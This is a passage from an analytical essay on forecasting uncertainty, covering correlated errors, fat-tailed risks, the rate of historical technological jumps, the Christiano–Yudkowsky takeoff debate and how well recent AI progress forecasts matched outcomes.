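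Suppose a forecast multiplies five estimates, each typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the forecast will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.5. If one cause pushes all five estimates in the same direction, the forecast will be wrong by a factor of about 7.6. A forecaster who assumes independence when the errors share a cause will therefore understate the uncertainty.

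Averaging many forecasts has the same weakness. If 100 forecasts have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.1. If a quarter of each forecast's error variance instead comes from an assumption they all share, the standard deviation of the average's error is 0.51, and even a million forecasts would not bring it below 0.5.

Shlyakhter found a sign of this in the US energy projections. He expected projections for combined sectors to be more reliable than those for single sectors, because some of the errors should cancel, but they were no more reliable relative to their stated uncertainty. A shared mistake, such as a wrong assumption about economic growth, would explain this, but it would also happen if forecasters gave the combined sectors ranges that were too narrow.

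Experts can share mistakes for a long time. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power, which for several decades were too low by roughly a factor of three. They list shared information, herding and vested interests among the reasons expert opinion can be biased. Agreement between different methods may also be weak evidence that a forecast is accurate. When Lafond and colleagues forecast technology costs from time alone and from cumulative production, the two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

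It can be hard to tell how much separate studies share data and assumptions. Weitzman took 22 studies of the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide and averaged the temperatures that each gave a 5% chance of exceeding, which came to about 7°C. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that this is correct only if all the studies used exactly the same data. If they are even partly independent, combining them should narrow the range. But if they also share a mistaken assumption, the range should be wider than their data alone would imply, and no one can judge from the published error bars whether this is so.

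A shared mistake can look like bias afterwards even if the forecasts were only too narrow. If 20 forecasts all depend on one assumption, which could prove too optimistic or too pessimistic, the forecaster has no reason to shift the central estimates but should widen the range of all 20 and expect them to miss together. If each forecast has a 5% chance of a bad miss, the forecaster should expect one bad miss on average, whether or not the errors are independent. But the chance that all 20 miss badly is practically zero if the errors are independent, and 5% if they depend entirely on the same assumption.

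### Unknown scale and expected loss

In a fat-tailed distribution, very rare outcomes can account for much of the average. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to "extremely unlikely" outcomes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses that label for probabilities of up to 5%. Quiggin notes that most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes, are also extremely unlikely by this definition.

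Weitzman made an extreme version of this argument. Economists usually assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. In a common formula, its value is C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, people who have lost 90% of their consumption value an extra unit 100 times as much as before. If the natural logarithm of consumption falls by y, the value of an extra unit is multiplied by exp(ηy).

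To find the expected value of an extra unit of consumption in the future, an economist multiplies its value after each possible fall in consumption by the probability of that fall, and adds up the results. If the logarithm of consumption is normally distributed with a known standard deviation, the probability of a large fall shrinks faster than the value grows, so the total is finite. If the standard deviation must be estimated from data, the logarithm follows a Student-t distribution. The probability then shrinks only as a power of the fall in the logarithm, while the value grows exponentially, so the total is infinite. Taken literally, this means that society should sacrifice almost everything to reduce the risk.

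Weitzman, who calls his general result the dismal theorem, does not take the infinity literally. He sets a floor under consumption, based on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation, with 1% and 0.1% of present consumption as illustrations. This makes the total finite but heavily dependent on a floor that no one knows how to choose. More data reduce the problem for any given floor, but no finite amount removes it for every possible floor.

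Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, argues that the value of an extra unit of consumption must have an upper limit, and that the thickness of the tail then matters much less. He compares an exponential distribution for future warming with a fat-tailed Pareto distribution, which follows a power law. Both give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C, but the chance of warming above 10°C is 0.67% under the exponential and 4.1% under the Pareto.

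In Pindyck's simple model, T degrees of warming reduce consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its present level. The table uses his formulas with η = 2 to calculate the expected value of an extra unit of consumption, where 1 is its value without warming. In each row, that unit's value stops rising once consumption has fallen to the level shown.

| Consumption at which the value stops rising | Exponential | Pareto |
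|---|---|---|
| 14% of the present level | 11 | 9 |
| 6% | 13 | 17 |
| 1% | 13 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 13 | 298 |
| No limit | 13 | infinite |

If the value stops rising at 14%, the thin-tailed distribution gives the stronger case for spending to limit warming, because it makes warming of a few degrees more likely. This supports Pindyck's view that planners need to consider the whole distribution. But Weitzman's concern remains if much deeper losses are possible. Moving between his two floors, 1% and 0.1%, changes the Pareto result almost fivefold but doesn't change the exponential result. Pindyck's model reaches those floors only at physically absurd temperatures, so these rows illustrate the mathematics and are not climate estimates.

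Nordhaus adds that the expected value is infinite only if the possible loss has no limit and either the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. He examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, along with a second set of economic disasters. The tails followed power laws with exponents between about 2.3 and 4.5, making them too thin to give an infinite result when η = 2. But these were national disasters, which other countries could help to relieve, so they may be a poor guide to a global one. Nordhaus also points out that if no policy could prevent the worst outcomes, they may have no bearing on which policy to choose.

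### Yes/no forecasts and the size of the outcome

A yes/no forecast gives the chance that something will pass a threshold, but not how far past it will go. Taleb argues that people can therefore be good at such forecasts and still make ruinous decisions. In one of his examples, a trader expects the market to rise but bets that it will fall. Suppose it has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. A rise is more likely, but the average change is a fall of 2.3%, so betting on a fall makes sense.

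Another of Taleb's examples is a fund that earns 1 − x² each day, where x is the size of the market's move in standard deviations. The fund predicts that the average daily move over a week will be less than 1. If the market moves by 1 on five days and not at all on the other two, the fund gains 2 units. If it stays still for six days and moves by 5 on the seventh, the fund loses 18. The average move is 0.71 in both weeks, so the prediction is correct both times.

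A planner might estimate the expected loss from a disaster by multiplying its probability by the smallest loss that counts as a disaster. The fatter the tail, the further this estimate falls below the true expected loss. The estimate is nearly right for a high threshold and a thin tail, but Taleb calculates that it would be too low by a factor of more than seven under the "80/20" Pareto distribution, in which 20% of people own 80% of the wealth.

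Greater uncertainty can lower the probability of success while raising the expected payoff. Taleb's example is venture capital, where riskier projects are less likely to succeed but earn more when they do.

In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) respond to a later article in which Taleb and others called research on superforecasters a "masquerade". Tetlock and colleagues say their forecasting tournaments were never meant to measure tails. The organisers chose questions that would soon have an answer, about events that the question writers gave a 10% to 90% chance. Tetlock and colleagues see forecasting and precaution as complementary. Better forecasters can detect more real threats for the same number of false alarms, while advocates of precaution want society to accept more false alarms.

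They illustrate this with approximate figures based on earlier tournaments. To warn of 84% of the events that happen, superforecasters would also have to give false warnings for 50% of those that don't, and ordinary forecasters for 67%.

Tetlock and colleagues also argue that precaution still depends on probabilities. Society can't prepare for every worst-case scenario, including those about genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider, so someone has to judge which are too improbable to act on. This is a good reply to anyone who would abandon probability judgments, but it doesn't show that people can judge very small probabilities well. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and say no one knows how quickly.

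Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to extreme risks, partly because forecasters must wait so long to learn whether they were right. For such risks, Tetlock and colleagues favour asking forecasters for a full distribution of outcomes, which would at least record how large they think an extreme event could be.

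## How often do technologies jump?

Very large jumps are rare in any one technology. The fullest count, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, implies that a typical measure of technological progress has roughly a 0.1% chance each year of jumping more than a century ahead of its earlier trend. This estimate is rough because the researchers went looking for jumps and a technology can jump on one measure while barely moving on another.

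### Measuring a jump in years

For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. It ended up with 38 trends (37 by one count) in 21 areas, such as ship size, explosives and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It chose trends that had usable data and seemed likely to contain a jump.

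AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the researchers measured jumps. At each new data point, they estimated the earlier rate of progress, usually as a straight line or as steady percentage growth. They calculated how many years the new advance would have taken at that rate, then subtracted the years that had passed. Suppose a record of 600 units had been rising by two units a year, and five years later someone reached 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers counted every jump of more than ten years and called those of more than 100 years large.

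A jump of a given size is less surprising if the earlier trend was erratic. A normalised error accounts for this by dividing by the standard deviation, but many of these records are too sparse for that. Instead, one researcher, Katja Grace, judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and AI Impacts calls those that did "robust".

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that caused robust jumps, each equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Grace would be surprised if further checking added or removed more than three events.

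| Year | Event | What jumped | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | About 2,100 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | About 1,300 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | About 230 |
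| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About 350 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

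Another 53 events caused smaller or less certain jumps. Five caused robust jumps of less than a century of progress, and the other 48 occurred in trends too unclear for Grace to call the jumps robust.

Ten events in the study caused a robust jump of more than a century. An earlier summary of the study reported 68 jumps, 37 of them that large, because it counted an event once for every trend in which it caused a jump and included uncertain cases. Counted the same way, the current totals are 88 jumps and 39 large ones. Those 39 came from 29 events, including the ten whose large jumps were robust.

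### Explosives, aeroplanes and superconductors

The largest jump in the table is in explosive power per weight. Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, calculated that this measure had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, and that the first nuclear weapons then doubled it more than eleven times. At about 550 years per doubling, eleven doublings represent some 6,000 years of progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* later raised the figure to about 7,000. It attributes the jump to nuclear reactions releasing far more energy than chemical ones.

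Progress remained faster after the jump than before it. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that the best explosive went from 4,500 times as powerful as TNT in 1945 to five million times by 1960. That is another ten doublings in 15 years.

The first non-stop transatlantic flight was a jump for a different reason. Aeroplanes had been getting steadily faster since 1903, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean, so ships kept the record for the fastest crossing. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best passenger liner. The record then reflected sixteen years of progress in aircraft speed all at once. Someone could have predicted the jump by following the speed and range of aeroplanes, but not by following only the record for crossings.

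Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. The first, discovered in 1911, worked only below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). The record then rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year, and physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that reached roughly that limit, and the next year a related material passed 90 kelvin. At the old rate, the first step would have taken 26 years and the second about 140. Although the first step was smaller, it contradicted the theory and so gave physicists a reason to search similar materials.

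### From counts to a yearly rate

For each trend, AI Impacts divided the number of large, robust jumps by the number of years of data, then averaged the results. This gave about 0.001 jumps per trend per year, or 0.1%. Dividing the total number of jumps by the total number of years gives only about 0.02%, because a few trends cover thousands of years with poor data. For example, if one trend has one jump in 100 years and another has one in 4,900, the average of their rates is 0.51% a year, but the pooled rate is 0.04%.

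We can check whether the rate has been higher in modern times. The ten events caused 14 jumps, because some affected several trends. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three, and the other 11 have all happened since 1800. If all 38 trends had complete data from 1800 to 2020, that would be 11 jumps in 8,360 trend-years, or 0.13% a year. Many of the records are much shorter, and if they cover half that period on average, the rate is 0.26%.

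If the rate is constant at 0.1% a year, a given trend has about a 1% chance of a large, robust jump within ten years. But someone who follows 50 unrelated trends has a 39% chance of seeing at least one in that time. Though rare, these jumps supplied on average 14% of all the progress in a trend.

Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace found a sharp change in the growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it is correct, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should expect faster progress than before the jump.

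### How far to trust the rate

Because its researchers sought out likely jumps, AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Nuño Sempere, in *a prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to avoid this selection bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not chosen them for their jumps. After quick reading on each, he judged that 12 had made a big jump. He guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving four, or roughly 10%.

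The technologies that jumped, excluding printing, took an average of 88 years to do so, counted from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. Sempere converted this into a chance of about 1% a year. Multiplying 10% by 1% gives 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' average.

The match depends on his guess of a third, so it is less impressive than it looks. If all 12 big jumps counted, the rate would be nearly 0.3%. On the other hand, an AI Impacts researcher pointed out in reply that some of the 50 entries, such as robotics, are broad fields. A field with many technologies may contain a jump somewhere even if each technology rarely jumps.

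Measuring jumps in years also makes them easy to find in slow fields and nearly impossible to find in fast ones. When explosives took 550 years to double in power, a 13% improvement equaled a century of progress. In a field that doubles every two years, a century of progress is 50 doublings, or an improvement of about a million billion times. AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in the ratings of chess programs, but Grace notes that one result in 2008 was four years ahead of the trend. A low rate of century-long jumps is therefore weak evidence of how often AI will run a few years ahead of forecasts.

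The assumed shape of the trend can affect the measured size of a jump as much as the data do. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing by a steady percentage. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. For explosives, assuming linear growth instead of steady percentage growth would increase the jump from thousands of years of progress to about three million.

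The choice of measure can also affect whether a technology appears to jump. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were a huge advance in power per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in power per dollar. It estimates that each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, compared with roughly $10,400 for a ton of TNT. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that, even including development costs, the bombs were competitive with firebombing during the war and about ten times cheaper by 1950. Measured by cost alone, this would have looked like rapid progress over several years rather than a single jump.

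Some jumps changed very little. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles high, yet it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Conversely, penicillin was an important drug but caused no measurable sudden drop in US deaths from syphilis, which were already falling quickly.

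AI Impacts found far more jumps in product features, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to what a product is for. The 16 trends in features had 4.6 jumps each on average, including uncertain ones, while the other 22 trends had 0.7. None of the trends that measured how well a product did its main job had a jump of more than a century, though there were only six of them. The pattern makes sense because if many people are already trying to improve something, they have probably found most of the easy gains, whereas a feature that few people care about can jump as soon as someone decides to pay for it.

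### Should we expect AI to improve smoothly?

This reasoning is central to a long-running dispute between the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They disagree about whether extremely powerful AI will emerge from a series of slightly weaker systems that have already transformed the economy, or arrive with little economic warning (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky expects the economy to stay close to its trend until an AI abruptly ends the world.

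Christiano argues that competition tends to make progress gradual. If a capability is worth a lot of money, people will pay for a worse version as soon as one exists, and the profits will fund the next version. New methods can improve faster than old ones, but he expects them to start out slightly worse, so a forecaster can follow both and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. He accepts that progress can be abrupt where little money has been invested. He explains the sudden success of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, partly by the move from lone programmers to a large team at DeepMind. An industry that has already spent trillions of dollars would leave much less room for such a leap.

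Yudkowsky replies that gradual changes in a technology can produce abrupt changes in what it does. His best example is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron produces some average number of new ones. If that number is 0.999, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion. He thinks AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold. (As Grace points out, this threshold is separate from the jump in explosive power, although people often cite nuclear weapons as an example of both.)

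Yudkowsky also argues from evolution that a small change in design can produce a very large gain in general ability. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but nothing close to a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, and that traits no one is optimising often change quickly. He expects AI developers, by contrast, to try to make their systems useful at every stage. Yudkowsky thinks the human case supports his argument whatever evolution was selecting for.

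The historical record supports Christiano on how often jumps happen, since progress in most of the trends AI Impacts studied was gradual even though its researchers had looked for exceptions. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) says its researchers know of no compelling argument that AI is more likely than other technologies to make a large jump, but considers the question open. The base rate can't settle whether self-improving AI has a threshold, because it comes from technologies, such as ships and bridges, that couldn't improve themselves.

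Yudkowsky is more convincing about what forecasters can see in advance. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view that progress can look gradual in retrospect, once people know what to plot, even if it didn't look gradual at the time. The 1919 flight fits this description, because it was much easier to see that aircraft speed was the right thing to plot after aeroplanes had crossed the ocean.

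Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet that would test their views. Christiano expected the value of AI coding assistants to grow fairly smoothly. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if they stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. Yudkowsky's forecast was spread so widely that few outcomes could count against it, while Christiano's was more informative and easier to prove wrong.

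### Nuclear energy came early and fusion came late

Some of the worst surprises involve technologies that have no trend to extrapolate. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason to think so, because physicists were firing charged particles at atoms, and so few hit a nucleus that the experiments used far more energy than they released.

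Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in London, read a report of the speech and soon thought of a way round the problem. If a nucleus hit by one neutron released two more, the reaction could sustain itself. He applied for a patent in 1934 but did not know which element would work. That year Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and split some of the nuclei without realising it. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of this splitting, called fission, in Berlin in December 1938.

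According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, physicists did not generally consider nuclear weapons plausible until about 1939. Early that year, by Szilard's account, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at only about 10%. Fermi's team achieved one in December 1942, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945, less than 12 years after Rutherford's speech.

Rutherford gave no date or probability, so we can't calculate how badly he missed. He was right about the methods he knew, but he barely allowed for undiscovered ones. A forecaster who had given nuclear power a small chance in 1933 could have raised it sharply after the discovery of fission, six years before the bomb. The wartime programme was secret, so most of the public had no warning until August 1945.

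Fusion power, which comes from joining light nuclei, has produced the opposite surprise by taking longer than expected. A Soviet reactor was supplying fission power to an electricity grid by 1954, nine years after the first fission bomb. The United States set off its first full-scale fusion device in 1952, so a forecaster who used fission as the reference class might have expected fusion power in about 1961. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades.

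The comparison with fission was misleading because the engineering is very different. A fission reactor can run at ordinary temperatures if it has enough of the right material in the right arrangement. Fusion fuel has to reach temperatures of around 100 million degrees and stay confined for long enough to react. It took until December 2022 for researchers, at the National Ignition Facility in California, to get more energy from a controlled fusion reaction than their lasers had delivered. Even then, the lasers drew about 100 times as much energy from the grid as the reaction released.

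## How badly have AI forecasts missed, and in which direction?

Since 2021, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests of its abilities, sometimes by several years. Superforecasters and the general public have tended to miss by the most. People who follow AI closely have done better, though a few have overestimated progress. Forecasts of AI's effects on the world have missed in both directions. AI companies' revenue grew much faster than most forecasters expected, but AI has not replaced radiologists, and self-driving taxis are years behind schedule.

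### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, including four about what AI systems could do. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to the actual results.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
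| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI did better than expected on all four. The experts' figures are not alarming, because events with a one-in-four chance happen often. The superforecasters' figures are worse, especially for the Olympiad. But better language models contributed to all four results, so the results are weaker evidence against the forecasters than four unrelated surprises would be.

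The participants expected too much of green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individuals in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend either.

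Those rules had an advantage because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen or about quantities that change slowly. On the AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change would have failed badly. Accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' estimates of existential risk, so we can't use the results to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust.

### Central forecasts and what happened

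The next table compares central forecasts with outcomes. The earliest forecast comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran with professional forecasters in 2021. Seven come from a survey in which the website AI Digest asked people around the start of 2025 to predict that year's AI progress. The last three are medians from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since June 2025. One LEAP question is about the 80% time horizon calculated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes 80% of the time.

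| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| AI Digest survey, 2025 | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench (machine-learning research), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
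| AI Digest survey | OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest survey | Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI Digest survey | Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.6% |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
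| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

The MATH forecast was the worst. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that many of Steinhardt's forecasters thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. If one of them gave such a score a 5% chance, using a normal distribution centred on 12.7%, the standard deviation would be 4.4 points and the normalised error about 8.5. With the same centre, the forecaster would have needed a standard deviation of 23 points to include the outcome in a 90% interval, and that interval would have started at minus 25%. A higher centre or a long upper tail would have made more sense.

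Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 were much closer. The best MATH score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score, 86.4%, was at the 66th. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that machine-learning researchers' calibration also improved by the second year, while the superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

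Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the AI Digest survey of 421 people, who were mostly junior and unusually bullish. Half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The median forecasts were almost exact on two of the five benchmarks, and the largest miss was 20 percentage points, on the hacking benchmark Cybench. Some respondents had thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because the scores might attract scrutiny.

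The revenue forecasts missed by more. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate overall than those who expected it later.

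### The expert panel and a forecaster's scorecard

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) should eventually provide better evidence than most earlier surveys, because it puts the same kinds of questions to a large group every month and records their uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe a group of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. On many of them, each person gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, so the organisers can later check the spread of the forecasts as well as their medians.

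About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts. The other half comes from the uncertainty each expert states, which a chart of their median answers leaves out. For example, only 23% of experts gave a median forecast of at least 90% on FrontierMath in 2030, but some of the others presumably gave such a score a reasonable chance.

Some LEAP questions will be harder to score. One asked whether the average panellist would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. This is a forecast of opinion, which may differ from a forecast of AI progress. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after readers objected to how it had presented this question.

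The early results suggest that panellists expected too little progress. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert did not expect the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems to reach 33% until the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the median forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two. The 2026 forecast was therefore only about three problems too low, but the forecast for reaching 33% was still about five years too late.

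LEAP's forecasts of the time horizon were out of date almost immediately. When the survey began on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median superforecaster expected it to reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

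Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, describes his own forecasting errors in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, well above most panellists' forecasts, but he puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

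He did better on other questions. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October, and the share of work tasks done with AI help was within his range. He may have been too optimistic only about revenue, since he expected leading AI companies to reach a combined $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, though his range allowed for less.

Todd blames two mistakes for most of the forecasts in which he underestimated AI progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. A forecaster in that position needs a range wide enough to cover both trends, because the midpoint may be wrong whichever one continues.

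He had also added percentage points when he should have multiplied. He now thinks that going from 2% to 4% on a hard test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every four months, it reaches 16% after a year. Someone who saw the first doubling and kept adding two points every four months would predict 8%.

By the end of 2025, Todd had corrected both mistakes, and he says his forecasts improved. His largest miss was on famous unsolved problems in mathematics, where many others' forecasts also missed.

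### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-documented forecast that overestimated the pace of progress is AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an advance that the scenario placed 12 months after publication would take about 18 months to arrive.

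In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified reached 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. But OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario at the end of 2025. By September 2026, according to Todd, the largest AI company was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion in the scenario.

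The estimated pace depends on how the graders average the predictions. They got 58% to 66% when they averaged by category, but 75% when they averaged the individual predictions. In July 2026 they raised their main estimate to about 75%, and the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. That update dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the higher estimate may partly reflect the change in what they measured. The scenario's biggest numerical error was overestimating public attention to AI. It also predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the graders have seen no sign of this.

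AI 2027 described the path its authors considered most likely. Because errors about dates are lopsided, the most likely date is usually earlier than the median. Lifland's median for an AI that codes better than the best humans was 2030, years later than in the scenario. Events could therefore unfold more slowly than in AI 2027 without being surprising under its authors' forecast distributions.

Some well-known predictions made no such allowance for delay. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the deep-learning methods behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States instead rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is a shortage. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* that Hinton has admitted his mistake.

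Forecasts of driverless cars went wrong in a similar way. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. At the end of 2024, driverless cars of all makes provided about 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips. The median LEAP expert expects 20% by 2030.

By September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions, four of which were too early. Those four were Hinton's and the predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The website covers the most publicized predictions, so we should expect it to find more exaggeration than a survey would.

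The website's one success was Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Christiano that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. But Yudkowsky had put the probability at only 16% or more and Christiano at 8%, so calling one right and the other wrong obscures how close their forecasts were.

Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic over the 18 months he reviewed. By his account, someone who heard them predict an advance in six months and assumed it would take six to 18 months would have done well.

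### Bias, too little spread, or both?

Over several years, superforecasters, the public and many experts have mostly underestimated how fast AI benchmark scores would rise. Forecasters have also revised their broader expectations upward. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters on the LEAP panel raised their average estimate of AI's eventual impact by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, and experts raised theirs by 0.20. If they keep having to revise upward, they should start raising their forecasts in advance.

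Evidence about spread is harder to find because most published forecasts are medians. Open Philanthropy (2023) examined 69 questions from a set that began in 2019 on Metaculus, where forecasters gave full distributions. The forecasts looked calibrated overall, with outcomes spread fairly evenly across the percentiles. But a breakdown by subject showed that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. These opposite biases cancelled in the overall results, much as they did for Hamill's three students.

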